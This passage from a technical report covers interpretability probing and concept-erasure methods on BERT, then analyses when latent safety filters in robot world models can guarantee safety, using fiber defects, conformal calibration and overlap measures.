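| Grammatical relation | 11% | 76% | 7% | 12% |

A probe could accurately identify where phrases start from BERT's representation, but removing this information did no harm, so the last stage of BERT apparently did not use it. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal. The result for grammatical relations is less useful because INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was nearly as harmful.

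A second control gives the true label back to the model and retrains its output layer. If performance recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the damage. Performance recovered fully for part of speech but only to 74% for the grammatical relation, so removing the relation had also destroyed other information.

Kumar and colleagues object that removal relies on a probe, which may itself use a correlate. In their two-coordinate case, the probe for rain weighted rain and slowness equally. Removing that direction replaces the slowness coordinate with

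(slowness − rain)/2.

For a typical rainy drive at (1, 1) and a typical dry one at (−1, −1), this is zero. A component that reads only slowness can no longer distinguish these drives, so the removal test would wrongly indicate that it used rain.

They confirmed this with text classifiers trained so that they could not use the concept. Removing the concept should not have affected these classifiers, but on a sentence-comparison task, repeated removal reduced them to guessing whenever the concept and the task label were correlated in the data. Stopping the removal early did not solve this, because it could leave a classifier more dependent on the concept than before.

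One reply is that INLP removes far more than it needs to. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT tests. With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three. Mean projection removes only one direction per class, based on the differences between class averages. For the grammatical relation, it removed 41 directions and lowered word accuracy to 79%, while removing 41 random directions left accuracy at 94%. With LEACE, which is designed to change the latents as little as possible, accuracy was 87% after targeted removal and 94% after random removal. With both methods, returning the true labels restored accuracy to about 97%.

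These methods avoid needless damage, but they cannot undo a correlation. *LEACE* (2023) includes a version for cases where the true label is available, which subtracts whatever a linear regression on the label predicts. With rain recorded as +1 and dry as −1, the slowness coordinate in the fleet's logs becomes slowness − 0.8 × rain:

| Drive | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, rain | 1 | 0.2 |
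| Slow, dry | 1 | 1.8 |
| Fast, rain | −1 | −1.8 |
| Fast, dry | −1 | −0.2 |

The average is now zero in both kinds of weather, so a linear probe fitted to all the drives cannot detect rain. But the typical slow and fast drives are much closer together, and among slow drives the coordinate now indicates the weather, which it did not before. He and colleagues prove that when a binary condition and a binary task label are correlated, linear erasure over the whole data set must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the condition linearly readable among cases with the same task label.

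The remedy is to remove only the differences between conditions within each task class. In the example, slow drives in rain and in dry weather have the same slowness, so the slowness coordinate stays intact. On chest X-rays, where a chest tube is strongly associated with the diagnosis, the method recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that LEACE had lost. It requires labels for both the condition and the task.

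Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) reply in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that the objection applies mainly to erasure. Researchers can instead change a property's value in the latent, such as from singular to plural, and give the model the edited latent. The paper judges an edit by how fully it changes the target property (completeness) and how little it changes others (selectivity). It measures both with separate probes, fitted on data in which the target and non-target properties are independent. In tests on BERT, edits to another value were far more reliable than erasure, but no method was reliable at every layer.

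They also argue that earlier critics tested only whether a model could be retrained to use a property after its removal. But Kumar and colleagues kept the classifier frozen in their main experiments.

For a braking system, a careful removal test would erase friction from the latent within narrow speed bands, compare the effect with that of removing random directions, and then restore the true friction value. A simulator allows a simpler test, in which an engineer repeats the same approach to an obstacle with a different friction coefficient, encodes both runs and compares the braking decisions. This test changes friction itself, so it needs no probe to locate friction in the latent. It shows whether the decision responds to friction, but not which part of the latent is responsible.

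## Whether a separable latent supports a safe decision

A simple braking system compares a reading from the latent with a threshold. A latent safety filter also predicts where a proposed action will lead, so the latent has to encode information about what causes future danger as well as signs of present danger. A linear probe usually tests only for signs of present danger.

### How a latent safety filter works

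Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, proposed these filters for failures that are easy to recognise in an image but hard to describe with equations, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. The filter takes four steps for each proposed action:

1. Encode the latest observation as a latent z.
2. Use the world model f to predict the next latent, f(z, a), under the proposed action a.
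3. Score the danger of the predicted latent.
4. Carry out the action if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise carry out a backup action.

The score in step 3 starts from a failure classifier ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure is under way. But a failure can become unavoidable before it is visible. If the robot yanks the bag up too fast, the sweets will spill whatever it does next. The filter therefore uses a value function,

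V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(f(z, a)) },

which is the lowest classifier score the robot will reach if it always takes the safest action. Suppose ℓ(z) is 2, braking leads to a latent with a value of 0.5, and continuing leads to one with a value of −1. Then V(z) is 0.5, so the robot can still avoid a failure, but only by braking. With a threshold of zero, the filter would replace "continue" with "brake".

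Nakamura and colleagues approximate V by reinforcement learning inside the world model, which avoids many real failures. In their tests, the filter cut failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered controller trained by imitation. They point out that even a perfect solution would assure safety only in the robot's "representation of the world".

Model-predictive shielding is a simpler version without a value function. The world model predicts the results of the next few planned actions, and a classifier gives each predicted latent a probability of failure. If the highest probability reaches a threshold, the robot switches to a fixed backup plan.

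In both versions, probing for failures already under way tests only whether a classifier could work, not the predictions or the backup action.

### Danger that the sensors do not show

Kim and colleagues tested filters on a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. They trained one world model on colour images and another on colour and infrared images. In a second task, the arm poured rice from a bottle, and the extra sensor measured touch. Linear probes on the encoded observations predicted whether the system was currently unsafe. Normalised information is the share of the uncertainty about this safety label that the probe removes.

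| Task and sensors | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Normalised information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour camera | 0.870 | 0.626 | 0.221 |
| Wax, infrared camera | 0.969 | 0.983 | 0.801 |
| Wax, both | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.853 |
| Rice, colour camera | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| Rice, touch sensor | 0.838 | 0.687 | 0.221 |
| Rice, both | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.968 |

For the wax, the other two scores show that the colour camera's images contain little information about overheating, although its accuracy looks respectable. The colour-only filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while the filter that also used infrared lifted it every time. Kim and colleagues call the colour camera's problem an estimation gap, meaning that the observations do not show whether the system is currently unsafe.

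On average, the colour-only filter intervened earlier than the filter with infrared, but its backup action usually left the pan on the hotplate. False predictions of overheating may explain this. Over 16 steps, the colour-only world model predicted overheating in 17% of the cases that stayed safe, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. Both missed about a fifth of the cases that did overheat. In one recording of the arm lifting the pan, the colour-only model wrongly predicted that the wax would overheat. If the model predicts overheating whether or not the arm lifts the pan, the filter has no basis for choosing to lift it.

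In one simulation, a vehicle heats up inside a hot disc, but the camera image shows burns only after the vehicle has left. The filter trained on camera images alone learned to keep the vehicle inside the disc, where it kept heating but no burn ever appeared. The filter trained on both camera and infrared images drove the vehicle out in time.

Kim and colleagues fixed the problem in the wax task by keeping the colour camera as the only input but training the world model to reconstruct the infrared image too. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The probe did not detect the improvement, as normalised information was only 0.15. However, the forecasts' F1 score (which weights precision and recall equally) rose from 0.899 for the original colour-only model to 0.943, compared with 0.986 for the model that received infrared. The world model had apparently learned that lifting the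 pan reduces the danger, although it still could not infer the wax's temperature. The probe also used only one encoded image, while the filter's latent combined information from earlier images and actions.

This remedy made the filter lift the pan earlier than necessary and at less consistent temperatures. The wax counted as overheated when its average brightness in the infrared image reached 0.75. When the filter lifted the pan, that brightness averaged 0.522, with a standard deviation of 0.208, compared with 0.695 and 0.073 for the filter that received infrared. Engineers still need an infrared camera to collect the training data.

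### Danger that lies ahead

The rice task has a prediction gap, in which a failure is easy to recognise once it happens but hard to forecast. The colour camera shows spilled rice but not whether the bottle is full, and the camera-only world model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the actions that caused one. With the touch sensor added, the model gave such a low estimate before a spill only once in 50 pours.

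The touch sensor scored poorly on the probe because it reveals little about rice on a plate. An engineer who chose sensors by probe score would have rejected the sensor that made the forecasts work.

Missing information probably does not fully explain why the camera-only model underestimated the risk of a spill. Half of the training recordings used a full bottle. If a motion would spill rice from any full bottle, the best forecast from the camera alone is about 50%, so forecasts below 20% were too low even for a model that could not tell whether the bottle was full.

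The two rice models' forecasts had almost the same average F1 scores, 0.988 and 0.991, but on the cases where they disagreed, the model with touch was right 75% of the time. A more useful probe would predict the outcome several steps ahead from the current latent and the planned actions, and would be scored only on moments before the failure becomes visible.

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, explain that small prediction errors compound during forecasting, so the forecasts drift away from the safety classifier's training data and the classifier's probabilities become unreliable. A probe that separates encoded observations may therefore fail on predicted latents, so it needs to be scored on those separately.

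### What conformal calibration guarantees and what it costs

Kim and colleagues address the prediction gap by adjusting the filter's threshold through conformal calibration, leaving the world model unchanged. They made the robot pour from a full bottle 50 times and, for each spill, recorded the highest failure probability that the world model had predicted for the actions that caused it. They wanted the filter to accept at most 12% of such actions, so they set the threshold at the sixth-lowest of the 50 probabilities (0.12 × (50 + 1), rounded down, is 6).

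If a new spill arises under the same conditions as the other 50, its predicted probability is equally likely to have any rank among the 51. The chance that it falls below the sixth lowest of the other 50 is therefore at most 6/51, or 11.8%. This bound does not depend on the quality of the latent. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) make the same point about a drone warning system, whose guarantee holds "regardless of classifier quality".

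The quality of the latent determines how many safe actions the filter refuses. If the latent contained no information about danger, safe and unsafe actions would have the same distribution of scores, so a filter that accepted only 2% of unsafe actions would accept only about 2% of safe ones.

The camera-only filter for the rice came close to this extreme:

| Filter | Threshold | Pours allowed, full bottle | Pours allowed, empty bottle |
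|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.02 | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 0.24 | 14% | 60% |

Both filters allowed about as many spills as intended, but the camera-only filter hardly distinguished full bottles from empty ones and prevented spills mainly by blocking pours.

The guarantee has several limits:

- **It is an average over possible calibration sets.** With 50 examples, the true share of accepted spills varies from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points.
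- **Low rates need many failures.** A limit of 2% requires at least 49 unsafe examples, and a limit of 0.1% requires 999.
- **It applies to each dangerous proposal.** If a robot proposed 50 independent unsafe actions and the filter accepted each with a probability of 2%, the chance of accepting at least one would be 64%.
- **It covers only the score that engineers calibrated.** Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, calibrate a measure of how similar a latent is to an image of a failure, then apply the same threshold to the value function. They acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover errors in the value function.

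New situations must also resemble the calibration data, and a filter's own interventions can change them, as the pauses did in the OpenVLA tests.

### Safe and unsafe states with the same latent

The most serious problem arises when a safe state and an unsafe one have the same latent. The set of physical states that an encoder maps to one latent is called a fiber. Any filter that uses only the latent and the proposed action makes the same decision for every state in a fiber. If an action is safe in one of those states and unsafe in another, the filter must be wrong about one of them.

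Mootz and colleagues measure how much this matters with the fiber defect,

D(z) = sup [h(x_z) − h(x)].

Here h(x) is the true safety of state x, with negative values for unsafe states, and x_z is a reference state chosen from the fiber. The supremum covers all reachable states in the fiber. D(z) is therefore the most that true safety can fall below the reference value while the latent stays the same.

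In the earlier braking example, an obstacle is 40 metres ahead, and the encoder keeps speed and distance but drops friction. Here h is 40 metres minus the braking distance, friction ranges from 0.2 on packed snow to 0.8 on dry asphalt, and dry asphalt is the reference.

| Speed | h on asphalt | h on snow | Fiber defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 33.6 m | 14.5 m | 19.1 m |
| 20 m/s | 14.5 m | −61.9 m | 76.5 m |

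A linear probe for friction would fail at both speeds, but at 10 m/s the filter can subtract the defect from the asphalt value and still leave 14.5 metres to spare. At 20 m/s, the same subtraction leaves too little room to stop, so the filter has to treat the car as possibly unable to stop.

### The bound on true safety

Many filters rely on a barrier, a function φ(z) that they keep from becoming negative. The filter chooses actions for which the world model predicts

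dφ/dt ≥ −αφ,

where α is a positive constant. The closer φ is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never crosses zero in the world model.

*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to allow for errors in that model. Suppose the latent's true rate of change differs from the prediction by at most γ, and the gradient of φ is at most L. Then the true rate of change of φ is at least −αφ − Lγ. When φ falls to −Lγ/α, this lower bound is zero, so φ cannot fall any further. The model error therefore requires a margin of σ = Lγ/α.

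That result limits φ, but true safety can still vary within a fiber. Lutkus and colleagues deal with this by certifying only latents to which no unsafe state maps. Mootz and colleagues subtract the fiber defect instead. If φ(z) is never greater than the true safety of the reference state, then

h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(σ + D_max),

where D_max is the largest defect over all the latents that the system can reach. This lower limit is negative, so it does not yet guarantee safety. The designer has to subtract σ + D_max from the barrier and check that the filter can still enforce the stricter version.

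*From Points to Sets* (2026) addresses a different uncertainty, an imprecise estimate of the current state. Its filter checks every latent that the estimate allows instead of just one. A simulated drone carrying a suspended load passed through a gate without a collision in 5 of 5 attempts with this filter, compared with 1 of 5 when the filter checked a single latent. More precise measurements would shrink the set of latents but not a fiber, which depends on what the encoder discards.

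### A hidden variable that grows

The two-coordinate system mentioned at the start of this report shows how a fiber defect can become infinite. Mootz and colleagues define it by

dx₁/dt = u, dx₂/dt = bx₁ − ax₂,

with true safety h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂. Here u is the command, and a, b and ℓ are constants, with ℓ greater than zero. The encoder keeps only x₁. If a is negative, x₂ tends to grow.

Suppose x₁ and u are both zero. If x₂ also starts at zero, it stays there and h remains 1. But if a is −1, ℓ is 0.5 and x₂ starts at 0.1, then

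h = 1 − 0.05e^t,

which falls below zero after about 3 time units and keeps falling. The latent is zero throughout both runs, and the world model predicts it perfectly. No function of the latents and commands can distinguish the runs, even with their full history, because those histories are identical.

This limits filters that monitor their own prediction errors. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) compares each predicted latent with the one encoded from the next observation. When the two disagree, the filter evaluates a wider set of latents around its next prediction and uses the lowest safety value in that set.

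Cao and Bansal tested their filter on a simulated car that suddenly went 1.5 times faster on a slippery patch. They compared it with two earlier filters, one that relied on disagreement among several predictions and another that relied on the consistency of its own safety values. Both of those signals stayed low and both cars crashed, while the new filter detected the prediction error and steered away. It could do so because the extra speed changed the observed latent. In the two-coordinate system the prediction error is always zero, so the filter would never become more cautious. On a real robot arm, the new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with about 18 for the others, and Cao and Bansal do not claim a formal safety guarantee.

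Ordinary training can produce encoders that discard growing variables. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) study predictive encoders trained with the usual penalty that keeps the latents spread out. They give linear examples in which an encoder minimises both the prediction loss and this penalty by keeping only the variables that decay on their own. They also prove that a controller can stabilise such a system from the latent only if every mode that does not decay remains detectable there.

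To remedy this, they add a training target that reconstructs the actions from the first and last latents of a sequence. In the linear case, perfect reconstruction preserves every direction that the actions can influence within that sequence, if the training actions vary enough. It does not ensure that the latent preserves conditions the robot cannot influence, such as the weather or the position of a fixed obstacle.

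### When a hidden variable is harmless

A discarded variable does not always prevent a safety guarantee. In the two-coordinate system, four changes would each make one possible:

- **Safety does not depend on x₂.** If h is 1 − x₁, every state in a fiber is equally safe.
- **The effect of x₂ levels off.** If h is 1 − x₁ − ℓ tanh(x₂), the hidden variable can never lower safety by more than ℓ. A filter that keeps 1 − x₁ − ℓ from becoming negative is safe even if x₂ grows without limit.
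- **x₂ affects the latent over time.** If dx₁/dt is u + cx₂, the filter can calculate x₂ as (dx₁/dt − u)/c. When c is 0.01, however, this multiplies any error in the measured rate of change by 100.
- **x₂ settles down.** If a is positive and x₁ stays bounded, x₂ stays bounded too, and the fiber defect is finite.

A finite defect can still be too large. Mootz and colleagues held x₁ at 0.5, set b to 1 and ℓ to 0.5, and started x₂ between −0.5 and 0.8. The barrier 1 − x₁ stayed at 0.5 whatever the value of a:

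| a | Upper limit of x₂ | Fiber defect | Barrier | Lowest true safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 or less | None | Infinite | 0.5 | No lower limit |

For linear systems, engineers can check for this problem before they train a filter. They find the directions that never affect the latent, pick out those that grow, and test whether safety depends on any of them. Under the theorem's conditions, a finite margin exists if and only if safety depends on none of these growing directions. Directions that neither grow nor shrink need a separate check.

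### Measuring the defect of learned encoders

Mootz and colleagues also estimated the fiber defect for a simulated cart that balances a pole on a track reaching 2 metres either side of the centre. Running off the track counted as unsafe. They trained 60 encoders that compressed the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation rate into two numbers. For half of the encoders, they added a term to the loss that rewarded a linear readout of the cart's position.

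| | Without readout term | With readout term |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of a linear probe for position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Average error of the latent model | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders for which the bound could certify any state | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

A probe's typical error, here 14 centimetres on a 4-metre track, is an average, so it can be small even when the fiber defect, which depends on the worst case, is large. In the encoders without the readout term, some pairs of almost identical latents came from one state near the centre of the track and another about 1.5 metres away. The latent model's error did not reveal this problem, and it was higher on average for the better encoders.

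Only one of the plain encoders let the cart leave the track, and the table excludes it from the last row. The others kept the cart on the track, but their margins used up the barrier's whole range, so the bound could not certify any state. The defects are also estimated from sampled states, so they cannot certify that an encoder is good, although they can reveal a poor one.

### Overlap: counting the safe actions a filter must refuse

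Calculating the fiber defect requires the true state and a numerical measure of safety. Engineers often have only logged actions labelled safe or hazardous, and two logged latents are almost never identical. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* therefore groups similar latents and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard. (A transition is one logged action with its starting state and outcome.)

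Suppose the data fall into three cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 20 |

Cells B and C contain 40 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse both cells to avoid every hazard, so it loses those 40 safe transitions. If it accepts cell B, it loses only 10 safe transitions but accepts 5 of the 25 hazards. By the same reasoning, the overlap is always the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can refuse while still refusing every hazard in the data.

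Overlap depends on the size of the cells. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any latent. Overlap is also sensitive to labelling errors, since one wrongly labelled hazard in cell A would raise it in the example from 40% to 100%. It is therefore most useful for comparing latents on the same data with the same number of cells.

The study made such a comparison with a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a maze. Only the camera images show where a block is in the ball's way. The researchers tried three filter designs. In the first, they trained a classifier on the planner's existing latent. In the second, they added the safety labels to the world model's training, much like the joint training of the grid encoders. In the third, they trained a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. They calibrated each filter to accept at most 2% of hazards.

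| | Planner's latent | Joint training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

All three filters met the 2% target within sampling error. But the two with high overlap accepted far more of the hazards that the block caused, and offset this by accepting fewer collisions with walls. A filter can therefore meet a conformal guarantee over all hazards and still have a high failure rate for one kind, so engineers should calibrate for each kind separately, or at least report each kind's failure rate.

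To check whether the latents contained the block's position, the researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in that position, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The filter with the separate encoder got both scenes right in 86% of pairs. The planner's encoder had received images of the block, so the information was lost in the encoder. Its training had included Toso and colleagues' action target, but pushing the ball cannot move the block, so that target did not train the encoder to keep the block's position.

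The separate encoder adds another network, and 6% of its runs ended in contact with a wall, compared with at most 1% for the other two designs, though those two often stopped the ball before it got anywhere. The separate encoder's advantage depends on how strict the filter is. At a limit of 20% instead of 2%, all three designs refused about 4% of safe actions. The comparison covers one maze and one world model.

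The researchers also trained the same small classifier on the full physical state, including the block's position. It refused 26% of safe actions, more than it did when trained on the separate encoder's latent. The full state contains everything needed for the decision, so the encoder apparently put the same information in a form that was easier for the classifier to use.

### How these measures relate to linear separability

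A latent can separate a condition perfectly even when no linear classifier can separate safe actions from hazardous ones. Suppose one coordinate of the latent records whether a block is on the left (−1) or right (+1), and the action is a push to the left (−1) or right (+1). The push is hazardous when the two numbers match. This is the XOR arrangement again, so no linear classifier of the latent and action together can identify the hazards. A small neural network can, and so can a separate linear classifier for each push direction.

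A fiber that contains both safe and hazardous cases for the same action is a much more serious problem. No classifier can separate cases that have the same latent, so the engineer has to change the encoder. If the observations themselves are identical, the robot needs another sensor or a longer history. Near-identical latents are almost as bad. In the maze, the planner's latents for the two scenes in a pair typically differed by about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between unrelated scenes. A classifier could use this gap in theory, but a little noise would erase it.

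For a linear probe that predicts whether an action is hazardous, fitted separately for each group of similar actions, the score and the overlap can be combined as follows:

| Linear score | Overlap | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The latent separates the decisions in a simple form | Calibrate a linear filter and test it on new drives |
| Low | Low | The boundary is curved or stepped | Train a nonlinear filter |
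| High | High | Cells straddle the boundary, or a few stray hazards spoil them | Use smaller cells and check the labels |
| Low | High | Safe and hazardous cases have nearly the same latent | Train a nonlinear filter on the raw observations to see whether the sensors or the encoder lost the information |

Numerical safety margins are often better targets for a probe than a single safe-or-unsafe label. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) study monitors that must check many combinations of basic requirements, such as "keep clear of pedestrians" and "stay below the speed limit". They prove that the margins for the basic requirements are the least information a monitor needs to evaluate every combination, if its calculations never reverse or amplify a change in the inputs. Fitting a linear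 regression to each margin would also avoid the problem that combined labels caused in the power-grid example.
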